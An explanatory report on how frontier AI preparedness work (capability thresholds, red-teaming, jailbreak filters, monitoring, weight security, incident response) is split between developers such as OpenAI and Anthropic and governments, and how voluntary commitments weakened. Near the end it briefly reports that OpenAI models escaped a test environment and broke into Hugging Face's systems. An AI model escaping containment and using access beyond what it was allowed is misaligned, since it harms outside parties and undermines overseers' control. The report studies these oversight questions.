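# How Safety and Preparedness Work Is Divided Between Frontier AI Developers and Governments

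## What preparedness work covers, and how companies took it on (2023 to mid-2024)

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks with little help. Some of these abilities could also help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into a power company's computers. Preparedness is the work done in advance to find such dangers in a model, reduce them, and get ready to respond if harm occurs anyway.

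In 2023 nearly all of this work fell to developers, under promises with no legal force. By 2026 California and the European Union had written parts of it into law, and the US government had begun to review some models before release. How to divide the rest is still in dispute.

### Six duties and one risk

Preparedness consists mainly of threat modelling, capability testing, adversarial robustness, monitoring, security of model weights, and incident response. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a useful example of what each involves, partly because few people want to remove that ability altogether. Defenders also need it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

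The work starts with threat modelling, which means setting out who might use a model to cause harm, what steps they would take, and which step stops them today. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, reasoned that attackers are held back by a shortage of working attacks on well-defended systems, since they can already buy minor flaws cheaply. Its example of such an attack was a "zero-click" exploit for the iPhone, which takes over a phone without its owner touching anything. The company therefore set its danger threshold at attacks on hardened targets. A developer can do this reasoning with hired security experts, but an intelligence agency may know things those experts don't, such as which groups are attacking and where they got stuck.

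Capability testing, or evaluation, measures whether the model can do what the threat model describes. Testers might give it a program with a planted flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and then turn it into an attack. Tests can easily underestimate a model, because one that fails when someone simply asks may succeed with better tools or a little extra training. OpenAI therefore promised to test versions specially trained for misuse, with the safeguards off. It also promised to repeat the tests whenever "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better methods, had more than doubled. During training, only the developer has the model. Later, private evaluators and government laboratories can also test it if the developer gives them access.

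Adversarial robustness is how well a model and its safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them. A developer trains its model to refuse to write an attack, then adds filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Users look for "jailbreaks", which are phrasings that get past the training and the filters. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices, recommends using examples of past jailbreaks to build the filters. Red-teaming, in which people play the attacker, tests whether the filters work. Outsiders can do this well, since ingenuity and many participants help, and government hackers could join in. The developer is responsible for fixing the weaknesses they find.

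Monitoring means watching how customers use a model, and how the model behaves inside the company, for signs of danger. If one account asks for a dozen exploits in an evening and the filters block most of them, the developer can warn the user, investigate, impose tighter limits or close the account. It can also check identities so that the same person does not return under another name. But a penetration tester, whom a firm pays to break into its own network, asks for much the same things as a criminal. Only the developer, or a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf, sees this traffic. The police and intelligence agencies see attacks from the victims' side. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, as several do, can no longer see most of how it is used.

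Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model elsewhere without the filters or monitoring and can train away the refusals. A single theft therefore undoes much of the work just described. Securing the weights takes ordinary computer security, limits on how many staff have access, and a system for catching insiders who abuse that access. The developer has to do this because it controls or rents the machines. It is doubtful that any company can do it alone against a foreign intelligence service.

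Incident response begins when prevention fails. The developer can suspend accounts, return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw the model. The UK government advised companies to practise their response with dry runs. But these measures do not help a hospital whose network is already down. Companies lack the powers and services needed to warn the next targets, coordinate repairs across industries and arrest the attacker.

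### Why the work might be shared

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has listed what the US government could contribute, and most of the list depends on things that only governments hold. National laboratories can test models against classified data on chemical and biological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers. The National Security Agency could help protect model weights from foreign states. CSET thinks even the option of that level of protection could take years to develop, because a model that serves huge numbers of untrusted users is hard to secure. Agencies can't share some intelligence because it would expose a source, but they can tell companies how they run their own secure facilities.

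CSET points to the Department of Homeland Security for handling emergencies, since it already works with the agencies responsible for electricity, water, hospitals and other essential services. An attack that begins with an AI model could spread from one of these services to another. CSET says the department and its partners would need to learn more about AI to do the job well.

Companies also hold information that governments need. The US government often paid for research on earlier technologies that mattered for national security, so it knew what was coming. But private firms developed frontier AI, and officials depend on them to learn what a new model can do. Developers also see attacks that agencies miss, and Microsoft and OpenAI watch for attackers together. Governments and companies would have to share information with each other. If companies won't volunteer it, a legislature can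 require disclosure or protect employees who report that their employer has broken its commitments. CSET recommends both, and warns that too much government secrecy about AI would create mistrust abroad.

There is also a financial reason to share the work. A developer that holds back a model for a month to strengthen its filters pays the whole cost of the delay, but the benefit of fewer break-ins goes to banks, hospitals and households, many of which are not its customers. Economists call something with benefits spread this widely a public good, and expect private firms to supply too little of it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this argument to frontier developers. They profit from being first to market, while most of the benefit of resilience goes to other people. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise trigger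 limits their managers' choices and gives regulators a commitment to hold them to.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players can each pay into a common pot to avert a shared disaster. When they do not know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who would all prefer to cooperate. Developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows exactly which model ability would lead to catastrophe, and no developer can be sure what the others will do when they reach it.

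Mengesha argues from incentives and does not measure what any company spends. The argument also fits some duties better than others. Weights are a developer's most valuable property, so it has its own reasons to guard them, but only up to their value to the business, which may be far less than the damage a thief could do. Planning for the aftermath of an attack earns the developer almost nothing, and Mengesha finds company policies weakest in this area. They cover testing and release in detail but include little on how companies, utilities and agencies would act together in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans as a remedy. The incentive argument implies that leaving a job to the market will probably produce less than people would want, but not that a government would do the job better.

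### How a capability threshold works

Capability thresholds tie the duties to a decision. A threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger protections in place before continuing. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical, and described how they work in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too sudden or too lasting to put right afterwards. Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. For each one, OpenAI writes a threat model and uses it to define the High and Critical levels. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm easier, while a Critical capability opens an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, the level depends on how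 much the model can do alone and against which targets. Under OpenAI's 2026 wording, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and building working exploits for them without human help.

After testing a model, OpenAI writes up the results in a Capabilities Report, which states whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and describes its protections in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever the company's release plans, because such a model can be dangerous before release. For example, someone might steal a model that can break into almost any computer system, or the model might act on its own inside the company.

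Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

Much of this rests on judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one extremely high, and finds it unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough. It also raises the concern that the High definition is based on automating hackers' work, when a model might give human hackers an enormous boost well before that point. A company can make up for vague thresholds by assuming the worst. OpenAI did so in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025) at Bloomberg. It later placed models up to and including GPT-5.6-Sol at High for cyber, below Critical.

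The UK government had proposed a stricter standard for thresholds in 2023. Under it, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers should set an earlier, more cautious threshold to avoid overshooting the real one. In the same document, the government conceded that no set of tests could yet detect every risk reliably, and this difficulty remains. A threshold determines in advance what the company will do at a given test result, which helps when a launch is near. But the result may be wrong, and in OpenAI's scheme the people who judge whether it is right work for the people who want to release the model.

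### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The arrangement began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first four, on safety and security, were to red-team models using their own staff and outside experts, share information about dangers with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

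From the start, the eight commitments included red-teaming for how a model could help people discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, while bearing in mind the defensive uses. None of them covers what a company should do once an attack is under way.

The promises were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They carried no penalties. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

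Anthropic went further that September by publishing a "responsible scaling policy", the first of its kind from a major developer. It credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, a research nonprofit. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to matter. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at Level 2.

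A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and surviving without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic defined the early signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. To avoid underestimating a model, Anthropic counted whatever it could do after further improvements costing less than 1% of what its training cost.

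Each level had deployment measures, for dangers that arise from use, and containment measures, for dangers that arise from the model merely existing. Level 3 containment meant security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. If its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. It had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model, a method it described as "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic added in a footnote that even if other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so.

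OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first Preparedness Framework, which it presented partly as a way to meet its White House commitments. This version set four levels of risk in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. The levels for cybersecurity were as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
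|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Release permitted |
| Medium | Makes skilled attackers markedly faster at key steps, for instance twice as fast | Release permitted |
| High | Builds demonstration exploits for valuable flaws in hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
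| Critical | Builds working exploits of every severity for all kinds of software, or invents and executes new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High |

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI would grade each model's risk twice, before and after adding safeguards. The first grade determined how closely the company had to guard the weights, since a thief would get the model without the safeguards. The second determined whether the company could release the model. Fortune (2025) summed up the old rule as a refusal to release anything above medium risk, which is right if "risk" means the risk left after safeguards. A model with High abilities could be released under the 2023 rules too, if safeguards lowered its risk to medium or below. In 2025, the company dropped the requirement that safeguards reduce risk to a named level.

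The first framework was also more explicit about power inside the company. OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group and could decide without it; the framework said the group had no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors could reverse a decision. OpenAI promised audits by qualified outsiders and safety drills at least once a year, to give staff practice in handling fast-moving emergencies, including ones in which business pressure conflicted with safety.

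By then governments had started to ask for such documents. The UK invited developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, and issued its catalogue of practices so that readers could compare the policies. It said it was not mandating anything. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen organisations jointly promised to publish such policies when they signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China.

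Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and commit in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. Governments had a mostly advisory role. Companies should, "as appropriate", set thresholds with input from their home governments and share with them details too sensitive to publish. No official was responsible for approving thresholds or checking results. Also at Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government.

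Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text called for both from every signatory. The eight companies that had published no framework included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

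The frameworks that did appear vary a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve against risk management practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. Some shortfall is to be expected when a young field is compared with industries that have decades of practice, but immaturity can't explain all of it, because a company that copied the best practice already in use at each of its peers would have scored 54%. The more serious complaint was that the wording was so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, have since found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened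 or dropped commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place after the revocation.

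The more durable step was to hire people who could test models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the November 2023 summit. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. A year later, Brookings credited it with leading government work on testing models before release, under agreements with the companies. The two institutes, forerunners of today's CAISI and UK AISI, could not require a company to hand over a model.

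### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Nobody in government was checking whether companies had kept their promises, so journalists and academics did. The first attempts came one year after the promises were made. MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, according to Wang and colleagues.

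Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, examined the wording of the commitments more closely. OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with the models themselves, and those at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies, said these programmes arguably satisfied the commitment because its wording was so loose. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text lists as something to look for. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor.

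Wang and colleagues then did this systematically by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. They applied these to all sixteen companies, for a total of 480 judgements. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest through discussion.

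The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, ranked in the top six and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This may be because the forum helps its members comply, including by publishing guidance, or because the commitments suited them better to begin with. Several of the other companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, do not mainly build frontier models, and a promise to protect unreleased model weights is less relevant to companies that have few of them.

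Security of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this does not match the individual companies' scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws was the second-weakest area, at 34%, which agrees with what Transformer had found. Some individual items within the other commitments scored even lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, both through agreements with the US institute, and only they red-teamed for every kind of risk on the White House list.

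These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing would score the same as a careless one. This matters most for the security of model weights, where secrecy can be prudent. Wang and colleagues accept the point, but observe that at least one company had disclosed something for each of the three weight-security items, so the others probably could have too. The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The highest average for any commitment was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, in large part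 because companies that generate neither passed automatically.

Wang and colleagues put most of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House had asked companies in quite different businesses for general promises and set up no way to monitor compliance. Even a report from each company six months later would have helped. Without such reports, no one can tell from the public record which of the practices that earned points began because of the commitments and which the companies would have adopted anyway.

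## How launch dates and rivals changed company commitments (2024 to early 2026)

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, days after the company launched its GPT-4o model. He wrote on X that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness, alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted this list and his criticism that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

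Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same week, had led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. According to unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to this work and never delivered it. Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders for "quite some time" about its priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups.

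Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied in a joint post. They pointed to their teams' work on releasing GPT-4 safely and to later improvements in monitoring for abuse, according to Silicon Republic. They agreed that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model. They wrote that they did not yet know when future models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

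Leike knew how much computing power his team received, so his complaint about it is credible. But his team did long-term research, and he gave no details about how OpenAI tested models just before launch. The evidence about that testing comes from the testers.

### Less time for testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, the Washington Post reported in July 2024. Company leaders had chosen a launch date in May, and three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February, had already noticed a pattern of rushed safety work.

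An unnamed representative of the preparedness team also confirmed that it had a single week for the tests. He said this was long enough to finish them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews test results, that it would have little time to study them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, had held back some multimedia features at first for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

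Both sides therefore agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. The GPT-4o case could not settle the question, because even the worried employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it made a bad result easier to act on. But it also protected the launch date, and it was useful only if a hurried committee recognised a bad result.

A year later the time had shrunk again. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had only days, according to a Financial Times report of April 2025 summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that some of GPT-4's dangers emerged only after two months of testing. City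 AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the new pace "reckless".

The Financial Times also reported two complaints about how OpenAI tested its models. One was that OpenAI had promised to test versions given extra training for misuse, but had done so only with older, less capable models. The other was that testers sometimes worked on "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI changed before release. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

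The eight testers knew how long they had access to a model and what they had no time to try. An outside tester with a few days' access would not necessarily know how long OpenAI's own staff had tested the model or what automated tests had found. None of the eight could say what a longer test of o3 would have found. The two-month figure for GPT-4 is the most informative detail because it concerns an actual discovery that a test of a few days could have missed.

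OpenAI's answer was automation. Johannes Heidecke, then head of its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said it could now improve a model often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated evaluations and still used experts for "deep dives", partly to check that the automated ones measured the right things. This is a reasonable case. If a company updates a model every few weeks and each test takes six months, the results will always be for a model it has already replaced. A computer can also repeat thousands of hacking exercises overnight, which a team of people cannot.

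Automation can save months of testing on models that are clearly harmless, but Anthropic's experience suggests that models nearer a threshold still need slower tests. The company reported in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily. If a model fails these tests, Anthropic can argue that the danger is low, but passing them doesn't show whether the model would really help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

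Companies sometimes limit a launch for safety. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o's multimedia features, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations. Anthropic also turned on its level 3 safeguards, including weapons filters, for the relevant models in May 2025. A partial launch costs a company less than a postponement because it can start selling at once, so these cases are weak evidence of how long a company would delay a launch if the safety problem affected the whole model.

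Safety reports also fell behind launches. According to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter about AI, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing that tool's report. Google had not yet published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available.

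The most recent account comes from David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng also says he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture was broken.

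OpenAI uses a method it calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a blog post relaying TechCrunch, reports Robinson's objection that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He cited a breach in which OpenAI's own systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach began when models escaped from a test environment, so delaying a launch would not by itself have prevented it. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

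### OpenAI's looser rules of April 2025

Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework. The new version drops the "medium" limit on the risk that remains after safeguards and requires only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

This made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its word. They had been able to compare a released model, safeguards included, with the written description of Medium, but "sufficiently" gave them no fixed standard to judge it by. They could still learn more about the company's reasoning if it published its new Safeguards Reports.

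OpenAI also dropped its promise to test versions of a model with extra training for misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had run those tests only on older models, dropping the promise brought the company's commitments into line with its practice.

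The most fiercely criticized change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has actually changed the risks people face, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

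Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it showed that competition governs the company's decisions. One argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get a dangerous ability from a rival, strict limits on OpenAI's model may stop very few attackers while hindering the people who defend computer systems.

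Together, the conditions could let the least careful developer set the standard for OpenAI's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. The fourth condition would let OpenAI drop to 51. The third might forbid it, but OpenAI could reason that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so its own change adds little risk. OpenAI also decides whether it has met the conditions, although its promises to announce the change and share information would at least let outsiders dispute that decision.

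Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the whole framework guarantees nothing. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users, to sort the framework's provisions by whether each one demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They found many requests and no demands. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it prioritized testing in only three.

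Their best evidence is that the chief executive, or someone he designates, still controls the Safety Advisory Group's membership, can overrule it, and decides the resources for testing. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. When a launch is a few days away, a group with those instructions has good reason to settle for a small fix.

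Other parts of the argument are weaker. The list of 24 risks includes unfair discrimination, inequality and environmental damage, which a plan for sudden, severe harm was not meant to cover. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias and some other problems elsewhere. They also say the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities because it no longer mentions that level. But the 2023 version also permitted those releases, and OpenAI had already released its o1 model with a Medium rating.

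Coggins and colleagues also say that Altman helps lead the board committee that oversees his safety decisions. He did when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, but by September he had left it and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to chair it, according to Obsolete. The board has the formal power to reverse the chief executive's decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that this check would work, since the board tried to remove Altman in 2023 and failed.

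Their broadest point, that the framework is only a PDF file, applies to every voluntary policy. OpenAI could replace each "may" with "must" and still rewrite the document a month later. Fixing that requires someone outside the company with the power to enforce the promise. Better drafting could fix the narrower problem, for example by requiring the board's approval whenever the chief executive overrules the advisory group.

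### Who ran preparedness at OpenAI

A framework that leaves so much to judgement depends on the people who apply it, and OpenAI changed them often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was head of preparedness until July 2024, when the company moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and held the post until about March 2025, then became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team.

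OpenAI told Obsolete that by then it had divided preparedness work among several teams and put decisions under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, a role that rotates every year. Staff did not always know who was doing what. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed through.

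OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, at a base salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job included building threat models, running evaluations, and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. In early 2026 Altman hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post had had no permanent holder for most of a year, during which OpenAI began planning as though any new model might reach its High threshold for cybersecurity.

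The new arrangement soon changed. Heidecke left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research divisions, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two accounts agree on the main fact, that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate dangers. Specialists may do each job better, but fewer people have time to consider a model as a whole, for instance one that falls just short of a threshold in two areas.

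### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed launch pressure with a promise to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The most detailed outside analysis is *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI. The main changes they describe are as follows.

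| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that Anthropic cannot make safe enough | Anthropic pauses development and release | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 | Level 3, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of model weights from foreign states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
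| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from looser safeguards and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's older promise was less firm than many readers thought. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception in a footnote. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, and would then press the US government to regulate. Like OpenAI's exception, this made the promise depend on what other companies did.

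Anthropic explained the change partly by what it had learned from the old policy. It said the old policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar plans within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to argue for new rules. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

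A single company also could not provide some of the protections that more capable models would need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

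Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would bring expensive new duties or even a pause. This gave the Anthropic staff interpreting unclear tests a bad incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

But the main justification is competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An example with invented numbers helps show when that argument works.

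### When waiting costs more than it saves

Companies A and B each have a model ready to launch. Each can launch now or spend another month improving its safeguards.

If both companies launch now, each earns $100 million before paying for any harm. Waiting a month costs a company $10 million in lost sales. If only one waits, the other takes $40 million of business from it. Launching without the extra safeguards causes $100 million of harm on average. The company responsible pays $20 million of that through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and other people bear the other $80 million. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars.

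| | B launches now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches now** | A 80, B 80 | A 120, B 50 |
| **A waits** | A 50, B 120 | A 90, B 90 |

If B launches now, A makes 80 by launching and 50 by waiting. If B waits, A makes 120 by launching and 90 by waiting. A therefore does better by launching, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both launch and make 80 each, although each would have made 90 if both had waited.

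If a law makes both companies wait, neither can take the other's customers, so waiting costs each company $10 million and saves it $20 million. Each is $10 million better off, and other people avoid $160 million of harm. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a law that requires a delay it would not choose alone.

In general, let *d* be the cost of the delay itself, *s* the business that moves to a rival, and *h* the part of the harm that the company has to pay for. A company that cares only about profit will wait alone when

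*h* > *d* + *s*.

If a rule binds both companies, they gain from waiting when *h* > *d*. The rule therefore helps the companies themselves whenever *h* is between *d* and *d* + *s*, which here means between $10 million and $50 million. If *h* were $5 million, both companies would oppose the rule, even though a delay costing each of them $10 million would still prevent $100 million of harm per launch. A law could also work by raising *h*. If each company had to pay $60 million of the harm it caused, both would wait even without a rule about launch dates.

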